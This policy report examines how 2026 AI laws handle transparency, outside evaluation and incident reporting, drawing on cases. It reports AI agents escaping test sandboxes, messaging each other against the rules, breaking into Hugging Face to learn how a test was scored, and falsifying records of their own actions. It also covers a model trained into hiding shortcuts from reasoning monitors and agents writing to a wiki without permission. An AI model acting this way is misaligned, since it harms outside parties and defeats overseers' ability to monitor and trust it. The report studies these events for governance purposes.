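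The law's effect is harder to isolate here than in the study of American mines, where some similar companies were not covered. Almost every leading AI developer sells in both California and the EU, so there is no such group to compare against. Comparing signatories of the Code with other companies doesn't solve this, because companies choose whether to sign. Signatories scored slightly higher in the 2025 transparency index, but their models had come out before the Code existed, so they were probably more open to begin with.

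### Reports that the public cannot see

All of these scores are based mainly on public documents, plus what companies choose to tell the researchers. The AI Office may already hold Model Reports with detailed test results, and California receives summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. If a company moved material from its system card to a confidential report, its public score would fall, although the officials who can order changes would know more than before.

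The Future of Life Institute gave Mistral an F for its safety framework and urged it to publish one. Mistral has signed the Code, so it must give the AI Office a complete framework if any of its models carries systemic risk. Outsiders cannot tell whether Mistral lacks a framework or has one it has not published.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organisations, warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly focus on disclosure "behind closed doors". Some of that material could be made public with fairly little effort. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers adapt the confidential quarterly reports they already write for California, removing the sensitive parts for publication. The AI Office could also publish statistics without revealing any company's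 secrets. As Zhu points out, the Office receives every update to a signatory's framework, so it could count the changes each signatory left unannounced.

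## Can anyone check what the documents say?

Suppose the provider of Heron's successor publishes a system card. It reports that the model answered only 12 of 100 hard virology questions correctly, and concludes that the model could not help anybody make a pathogen. A reader would have three things to check:

- **Is the report true?** The company might have lied, or copied the wrong figure.
- **Is the test sound?** With better instructions or more time, the model might have answered 60 questions correctly.
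- **Does the conclusion follow?** An attacker might need help with something the questions did not cover.

Even long, careful documents contain honest mistakes. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026). The summary had called the alignment risk, roughly the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, "low", while a later section called it "very low". The card had also described a change to how one benchmark was graded, but the published scores did not yet reflect that change. Any careful reader could have noticed that the two sections disagreed, but finding the grading mistake required the company's test records.

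### Outside evaluators

The Code requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. Besides the exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models, an appendix to the chapter by Samwald and colleagues allows one exception, for a company that started looking early but could not appoint anyone qualified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. A company that finds nobody may still release the model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

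The think tank interface recommended a stricter rule, under which a company could go without an external evaluator only if it had searched for four weeks and found none. It also recommended an accreditation scheme for evaluators. The Code has no such scheme, so each company picks its own evaluators and explains the choice in its Model Report.

Under the Code, an evaluator is independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. An evaluator that earns 5% of its income from one developer is freer to criticise it than one that earns 60%, but the Code sets no income threshold for dependence. Even an unpaid evaluator may be reluctant to criticise a company that it hopes will invite it back.

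The Code is more specific about access. Where appropriate, outside evaluators should get the same access as the company's own testers, including the model's written reasoning, its internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator who can test only the finished product could mistake the model's refusal to answer for a lack of knowledge. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' tests without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass them.

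After release, signatories must give an adequate number of evaluators free access and must not retaliate against those who follow the rules. They can delay publication of a finding for 30 business days, or longer if publishing would materially increase the risk. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 less than three months after Mythos 5.1, so a six-week delay may mean that a finding about one model comes out when customers are about to move to the next.

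### What METR saw at Anthropic

Early in 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, that is, secretly work against the people using or overseeing it. The review covered two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR received the report without redactions, while five passages were missing from the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), a later review of another Anthropic report. METR also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

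METR also reviewed the redactions, considering how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had fairly balanced redaction against the public's interest in transparency, and whether the missing material was important. Readers who cannot see a redacted passage can at least learn whether an outside reviewer thinks it is important.

METR generally agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low but disagreed with parts of the argument, according to a machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*. METR was concerned that the model's ability to recognise tests might weaken the evidence about its behaviour, and that Anthropic might have missed some misbehaviour. Both objections are about the soundness of the tests, and a reader who looked only at the verdict would not see them.

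A reviewer of this kind starts from the company's own argument and mostly sees what the company hands over. METR went further in a pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR test internal models and read those models' reasoning. According to METR, the companies could decide which confidential evidence it published but had no editorial control over the report. METR also said that, except where noted, it left out nothing important to its conclusions.

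All of this was voluntary. Anthropic's policy commits it only to "work towards a practice of" seeking outside review of its risk reports, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not.

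### Auditors and government institutes

An auditor checks whether a company did what it promised. If a company's safety framework includes a promise of two independent attempts to defeat a model's biological safeguards, an auditor can look for two contracts, two reports and a decision dated after both reports. Audits are a good way to catch false statements, and Illinois will require them from 2028 (the White House Accord includes a promise of auditors sooner). But an auditor who finds all the paperwork in order may still not know whether the two teams were any good at attacking the safeguards.

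Government institutes can judge some tests better than private evaluators can. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that state evaluators have unique capability and expertise on national security risks. A private evaluator may be unable to tell whether a model's answer about a nerve agent would work, and may not be allowed to see the classified research needed to find out. The AI Office can also test models itself, but it has had that power only since August.

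### Employees

Engineers who ran a test usually know whether the published account of it is true. Since late November 2025 they have been able to contact the AI Office through a secure online tool, anonymously if they wish. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among its intended users. This group is much wider than the one California's SB 53 protects. Whistleblowers can attach documents, and according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, officials can ask them follow-up questions without learning who they are.

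Legal protection against retaliation covers reports about breaches of the AI Act only from 2 August 2026, according to the Commission, as reported in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. People who reported certain other matters, such as product safety, may have had protection earlier. EU law may also do little for an engineer fired in San Francisco. For that person, anonymity is probably the better protection, unless so few people had seen the document that the company could work out who reported it.

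In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). Korbak said the company told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

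Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. The dispute could still affect outside reviews, because reviewers depend on frank answers from staff, and staff who fear for their jobs will say less. The Code offers these staff little protection. It lists the absence of retaliation as one sign of a healthy culture, but mainly for people who take their concerns to the authorities, which do not include METR.

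Employees can also resign and speak publicly. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, did so on 3 October. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he had written the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

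OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

Robinson complained that the company rushed from launch to launch without enough care. Constantin's account of the essay contains no accusation that the safety reports were false. If Robinson is right, a report could be entirely accurate and still describe work that needed another two months. An auditor would probably miss that, but the person who wrote the reports might notice it.

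### Why a low score is weak evidence of safety

If a model does well on a test of dangerous abilities, it very probably has them, unless it saw the answers in training. A low score is much harder to interpret.

The testers may have failed to draw out what the model can do. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a hacking task on each independent attempt, a tester who tries once will probably record a failure. With five attempts the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%, and with 100 attempts it is over 99%. A criminal can run the model 100 times and see at once which attempt got into the network. Repetition helps less in biology, where finding out which of 100 sets of instructions worked would take weeks in a laboratory. Better tools, longer thinking time and further training can also raise a model's score.

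The test may not resemble real use either. Multiple-choice questions about viruses do not show whether a model can help a beginner work out why his cell cultures keep dying. They can also overstate a model's practical ability, since a model that knows the textbook answer may be useless in the lab.

Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested. If a model then behaves differently, the test results are a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Signatories of the Code have to guard against this, but they cannot be sure they have succeeded.

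A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and that a model without it always scores low. If the test detects the ability 90% of the time, a low score reduces the chance to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

If the test detects it only 40% of the time, the chance falls to 6.3%. The published score might be the same in both cases. A second test with the same weakness would add little, because a model that got past the first would probably get past the second.

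### What a test report should contain

Readers can judge how good a test was only if the report describes it properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. Under this standard, reports should explain how a test relates to a real threat, how the testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how the model and any human comparison group performed, and how the company interpreted the results.

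The Code sets similar standards for the tests. They must have internal validity (the result is accurate for the test as run), external validity (the result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility (others can get the same result). The Code suggests showing these through large samples, repeated runs under different conditions, checks that test questions did not leak into the training data, and a description of how the test differs from the real world. A company could also give the AI Office the test data and code.

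Public reports meet such standards only in part. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight companies' reports with the Code, records some good practice, such as hacking tests with flexible limits on the length of the model's output and weapons tests scored over five attempts. But the 2025 transparency index found that many reports gave too little detail for others to repeat the tests, and that none adequately covered the overlap between training data and test questions. An unreported overlap would make a model look more capable than it is, which is the safer error in weapons tests. Missing information about how hard the testers tried is more worrying, because weak testing could miss an ability without readers knowing.

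Even when the test questions are too dangerous to publish, a company could say how many there were, how many attempts the model had, which safeguards were switched off and how well experts did.

### Anthropic's judgement on biological weapons

Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with novel ones (CB-2). The company judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, according to *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*. It concluded in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, and in November that Mythos 5.2 was too.

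MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), a critical review of the September decision, explains that a model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to replace the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a novel weapon. Most of Anthropic's case was that the model had failed in red-teaming, sessions in which experts and non-experts try to get dangerous help from it. The model had not shown strategic judgement or expert-level ideas, and its confidence in its technical guidance did not match how often it was right. MCNAIR pointed out how much the decision depended on people's work in these sessions. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of, on designing RNA sequences, had first appeared in May with an earlier model.

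Red-teaming by experts resembles real use far more than a quiz does, so it is a sensible basis for the decision. But it is expensive, which limits the number of trials. If eight teams each tried to plan a weapon with a model's help and all failed, a true success rate as high as 31% would still be consistent with that result at the usual 95% level of confidence. (The eight teams are invented.)

The failures also do not fully support the conclusion. A well-resourced team might already have someone with excellent strategic judgement and lack only one rare technical skill. If the model could supply that skill, its poor judgement would hardly matter. To support its argument, Anthropic therefore needs evidence about each skill separately, as well as about the model's performance as an all-round adviser.

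According to the document tracker ConductAtlas, Anthropic also reworded the CB-2 threshold itself, called the change a clarification, and applied the arguments from earlier system cards to the new wording without repeating the analysis. That is reasonable if the meaning stayed the same, but if it changed, some of the old evidence applies to a slightly different threshold.

Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic about Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. If models improve gradually, testers should see partial successes before one crosses the threshold. After a jump, the first model to show signs of the ability would already be past the threshold, and the company would have to notice this in the few weeks before release. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes extra levels between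 CB-1 and CB-2, based on whether a model removes particular bottlenecks in making a weapon. These levels would help much more with gradual progress than with a jump.

In addition to applying the threshold, Anthropic gives only vetted organisations access to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says this is because the model is highly capable in biology and cybersecurity. If the judgement on CB-2 proved wrong, the company could withdraw access.

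### A training mistake that Google disclosed

In October 2026 Google described a mistake that outsiders would have struggled to discover. During a training run, it had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) reports that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, although much of the misbehaviour had just become harder to see.

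An outside evaluator with access to the finished model could read its reasoning and perhaps notice that something was missing. To find the cause, the evaluator would need the training records, or an engineer willing to explain them.

The Code comes closest to requiring this disclosure. Signatories, who include Google, must describe the limitations of their safeguards in the Model Report, and the Code's example is training that makes bad behaviour harder to identify later. The duty to report that a model's written reasoning has become harder to follow may also apply. Google would probably have had to tell the AI Office if the affected model went on sale and carried systemic risk. The duty is much less clear if the model was an experiment that Google discarded.

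No law seems to have required Google to tell the public. The public summaries under the Code and SB 53 could be accurate without mentioning one faulty training run. The unmentioned shortcuts would probably not count as a critical safety incident, because deception counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Google's disclosure lets other developers check their own training for the same fault. Google also used the episode to support its existing policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning. A company that had made the same mistake in a product it advertised as easy to monitor would have much less reason to disclose it.

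## What did the incidents of 2026 show about reporting and enforcement?

Google did not have to disclose its training mistake, but Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to report any "serious incident" in which the model plays a part. The provider must tell the AI Office, and where appropriate national authorities, "without undue delay", and describe possible corrective measures. According to Wei and Heim, only the EU and China had adopted such a duty for general-purpose AI by July 2025. The EU's rule had its first serious test in the summer of 2026.

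### What providers must report, and how fast

DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

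The Act gives model providers no deadline in days. The Code does, as a law firm sets out in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*:

| Type of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

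The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. A hack has a shorter deadline than a death, which makes sense because intruders may still be inside other people's computers while the company writes its report.

The first report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence, the company's response and any advice to the authorities. If the company doesn't know something yet, it records the gap. It then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Within 60 days of resolving it, the company sends a final report, which adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns, such as earlier near misses.

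The five-day category has no exact counterpart in the Act, whose definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A break-in might count as serious harm to property or violate data-protection rules. If it does neither, only the Code requires a report, and a company that has not signed the Code could argue that it does not have to report the break-in.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers the parallel duty for high-risk systems, gives incident reports two aims, early warning and accountability. The definition of a "serious" incident suits accountability better, because it covers only incidents that have already led to harm.

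### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents in isolated environments without direct internet access and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities. Some of the agents escaped these environments, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for some of the company's systems.

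OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, was also involved and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI. CyberScoop reported the June alert, and Fortune (2026) took the dates of the attack from Hugging Face's own account.

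| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags the agents' activity, but OpenAI lets the run continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents overload an internal server. OpenAI opens a security incident, fixes the flaws it has found and soon resumes testing |
| 9–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
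| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

OpenAI learned of its role in the attack partly from the victim, Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events of 20 July from a talk by OpenAI staff. During its investigation, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

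### Did OpenAI report in time?

If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, the Code required a first report by 25 July. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a later article about a different incident, says that OpenAI did notify the AI Office. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. That would put OpenAI's notice no later than 21 July, at least four days before the deadline. However, an informal warning may not have contained everything a first report requires, and the date of the formal report is not public.

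The reporting period arguably began earlier, by 5 July, when OpenAI was already dealing with agents that had broken into one of its own servers. If that was a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report was due by 10 July, one day before the agents got into Hugging Face's production servers. The AI Office would be very unlikely to have stopped the tests within a day. But OpenAI staff who had to write down the chain of events might have found their colleagues' observations from May and reconsidered running the same agents.

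OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled the July server failure did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Any deadline that depends on awareness has this weakness, because it gives more time to a company whose teams don't share information. A regulator could treat a company as knowing whatever its employees know, but then the deadline might have started running in May, when nobody had recognised what they were looking at.

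The server failure was also the kind of near miss that airlines failed to learn from in the study by Madsen and colleagues. OpenAI repaired the server but overlooked the larger danger that its agents were cooperating to get around its controls.

### What METR found

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for a total of six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

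Faults in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. These agents looked for a way to cheat and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Some recognised that this was outside their task but joined in anyway. The agents gained nothing from the attack because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to get past.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all on a small scale. Companies use such records to reconstruct events for their incident reports, so a model that could alter the records more thoroughly might leave a company unable to give a true account.

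METR described the limits of its work. Its researchers relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, but METR said that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also acknowledged that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

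METR's investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July. It did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, so METR did not examine how OpenAI had missed the earlier signs or when OpenAI's leaders first knew. A regulator would most need those facts to judge whether the company reported on time.

### Three more incidents

The AI Office also asked about an incident at Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations.

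Two further incidents involved OpenAI's agents. In May, thousands of them took over a German-language wiki and posted about 18,000 messages. The agents had permission to read the site but not to write on it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Also in May, OpenAI agents used RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said in September that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said its agents had done harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

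A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident. Accounts conflict on whether the company reported the wiki incident. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but Euractiv wrote eleven days later that the company had not reported it. Regnier's statement is the more direct evidence. OpenAI may have filed the report only after the story came out, but the Commission has refused to say when it arrived.

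OpenAI may not have owed a report on the wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and agents filling a dormant wiki with chatter hardly amounts to serious harm to property. He adds that the Act does not mention near misses, though the Code does. Under the Code, a near miss can require a company to reassess its safety framework or update a Model Report, but it does not by itself trigger the incident deadlines.

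This is a serious gap in an early-warning system. The wiki incident in May showed that large numbers of agents could find a shared place to communicate and ignore the limits on their access. In July, other agents did much the same before reaching Hugging Face. If the AI Office had received a short report in May, it could have asked OpenAI how it was keeping its agents apart.

### What disclosure achieved

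People outside OpenAI were the first to report each of its three incidents publicly. But the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, notes that almost everything known about the attack on Hugging Face comes from the company responsible for it. Only OpenAI had the records needed to explain the damage that outsiders saw.

Some of the disclosures clearly helped. OpenAI reported the flaws its agents had exploited to the software's maker, so that the maker could fix them for other customers. Hugging Face's reply about the cancelled credentials gave OpenAI information that its own monitoring had not provided. Other developers can now check whether their agents are communicating without permission.

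OpenAI also announced stricter isolation for its tests, tighter control of internet access and much more monitoring of its models' reasoning. It delayed some large training runs. The company would probably have taken some of these steps after discovering the attack even if it had told nobody. Publicity is more likely to have affected its reporting practices. In the week after the researchers published their account of RubyGems, OpenAI disclosed more cases of misbehaviour and set up an internal procedure for reporting them faster.

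None of the documents described in earlier sections had to disclose the danger in advance. The model that caused most of the damage was for internal use only, so no Model Report was required. It had no public system card either, so Hugging Face could not have looked up the model before the attack.

### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, lists them by article:

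- **Article 91:** it can demand documents and information.
- **Article 92:** it can test a model, or have someone else test it, and demand the access this requires.
- **Article 93:** it can order a provider to comply or reduce a risk, and can restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled.
- **Article 101:** it can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

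The fines also apply to false, incomplete or misleading answers and to a refusal of access. Before issuing an order, the Commission will usually talk to the provider, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the powers as escalating, starting with questions.

Withdrawal is the most severe of these measures, but it would have made little difference to the research model at the centre of the July attack. OpenAI had never put that model on the market, and the company deactivated it after the attack. The Commission would have to threaten OpenAI's products or revenue instead.

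The enforcement unit had 36 people when its powers began, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The unit sent its first round of questions to more than 30 providers, so it had about one official per company. By comparison, METR needed three researchers to study a few days of one incident.

### From questions to investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives the date as 24 August. Companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. According to Cornelißen, the requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office, and the Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

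By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. The next day, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said on 14 October that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of model use. Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients and that the requests concerned the summer's break-ins. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which retells the Euronews report.

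*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent further questions in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. The Commission also followed up a published warning by asking about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, as OpenAI had disclosed in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. In the same month, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies declare.

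On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

By then, 137 days had passed since OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. In that time, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic had released two new versions of Mythos, so the AI Office was sending questions about one generation of models while the next was reaching customers. A careful investigation takes time, and the Office lacked formal powers for the first 13 of the 137 days.

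### Does the Act cover tests of unreleased models?

The companies may argue that the AI Act does not apply to these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" that takes place "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the attack probably falls outside the duty to report serious incidents. He reads that duty as applying to providers of models on the market, and OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally when the attack happened.

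Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue instead that the July attack was reportable, although they warn that future incidents may not be. Several arguments could bring the attack under the Act.

The most straightforward argument concerns GPT-5.6 Sol. It was already available in Europe, so a test of it in July came after its release. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version with fewer safeguards, which customers could not use. But the Commission's guidelines generally treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model, and lowering the safeguards for a test seems an even smaller change. However, this argument covers only what Sol did, and the unreleased model caused most of the damage.

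Article 55's duty to mitigate systemic risks also covers risks from a model's development, and that part of the duty would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. Recital 97 supports the same reading, as do the guidelines, which count a model's lifecycle from the start of its first large training run. These texts support applying the Act before release to a model that a company intends to sell. They give weaker support for applying it to a prototype that the company never meant to release, and neither a recital nor the guidelines can override an article.

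The incident does not fit the exception for real-world testing well, even though the agents attacked real servers. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, whereas OpenAI had planned a laboratory test and the attack was an accident. Still, it would be strange if a company that carefully arranged a real-world trial had more duties than one that let its agents escape.

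The Commission may prefer not to rely on the definition of a serious incident. According to Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report, officials could treat the events as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The AI Office could then ask whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate, instead of arguing about how much harm Hugging Face suffered. Article 2(8) would still be an obstacle to this approach.

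The wider reading seems better for an incident involving a model already on sale. If only the unreleased prototype had attacked Hugging Face, the narrower reading would be much harder to rebut, although the harm to the victim would have been the same. Under that reading, a company could keep its most capable model for internal research and owe the AI Office no report if the model escaped. OpenAI's signature on the Code helps a little, since its incident commitments cover a model's whole life, but the Code cannot extend the Act.

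Küsters suggests that the Commission state how companies must report incidents that occur in pre-release tests. He compares AI with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on both test flights and ordinary flights. The Commission could issue new guidance quickly, but only the Court of Justice or an amendment to the Act could settle the question.

### California's suit

California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported that month. The caption of the complaint cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance and does not mention SB 53. In California's view, the attack had not met SB 53's reporting threshold.

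The older laws help the state because a public-nuisance claim concerns the harm itself, not a missing report or a broken promise. The state is seeking civil penalties, an injunction and abatement, meaning a court order to stop the nuisance. If it wins, a judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models, including those it never releases, whereas SB 53 gives officials no power to require such changes.

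California can also use OpenAI's published account of the attack as evidence against the company. In the EU, signatories of the Code have agreed that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but that agreement does not bind a California court. A company that discovers a similar escape next year may therefore describe it less fully than OpenAI did.

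## Is disclosure enough, or are binding limits needed?

The laws in force in 2026 make companies report on catastrophic risk but mostly let them decide how much risk to accept. Some people think this is the right way to start, while others think it is far too weak. Several companies complain that the duties are already too demanding. Some also worry that published promises do harm by reassuring people without protecting them.

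### Disclosure first, limits later

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes a detailed case for starting with disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. Bommasani and colleagues take no position on any particular bill. They point out that testing AI models is not yet a rigorous science, and that experts disagree about whether AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control are months or decades away. A legislator who mandates a particular safeguard now may choose the wrong one. Bommasani and colleagues therefore favour policies that produce evidence, such as publishing safety practices, reporting incidents and protecting outside researchers from retaliation, so that later laws can target the risks that turn out to be serious.

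Anthropic supported SB 53 on similar grounds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had worried that the "precise tests" in SB 1047 would soon be out of date, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic (2025) also said in its endorsement that without a legal duty to disclose, competition could push companies to cut back their existing safety programmes.

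There is also a political argument for disclosure, since enacting a disclosure law does more good than proposing a strict bill that fails. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers American state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest bills had stalled while modest ones resembling companies' existing practice had become law.

Disclosure has already provided some of the evidence about risk. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic reported adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Bommasani and colleagues cited both reports as signs that the risk had grown, though the companies had published them voluntarily.

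But the evidence may arrive too late. Bommasani and colleagues quote an international scientific report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early measures may prove useless, but waiting "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible". Disclosure helps only if somebody acts on the evidence, and SB 53 specifies no test result that would trigger a binding limit.

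The history in the California report also gives some support to binding limits. Good evidence that smoking caused lung cancer existed in the 1950s, yet the first federal rule, in 1966, required only a mild warning on cigarette packets. In all three of the report's short success stories (pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts), the government set binding rules for the product. Building codes took a great deal of trial and error to get right, as a defender of disclosure could point out. But engineers could learn from buildings that collapsed, and that method can't work for human extinction because no one would survive to learn from it.

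### Developers who now want limits

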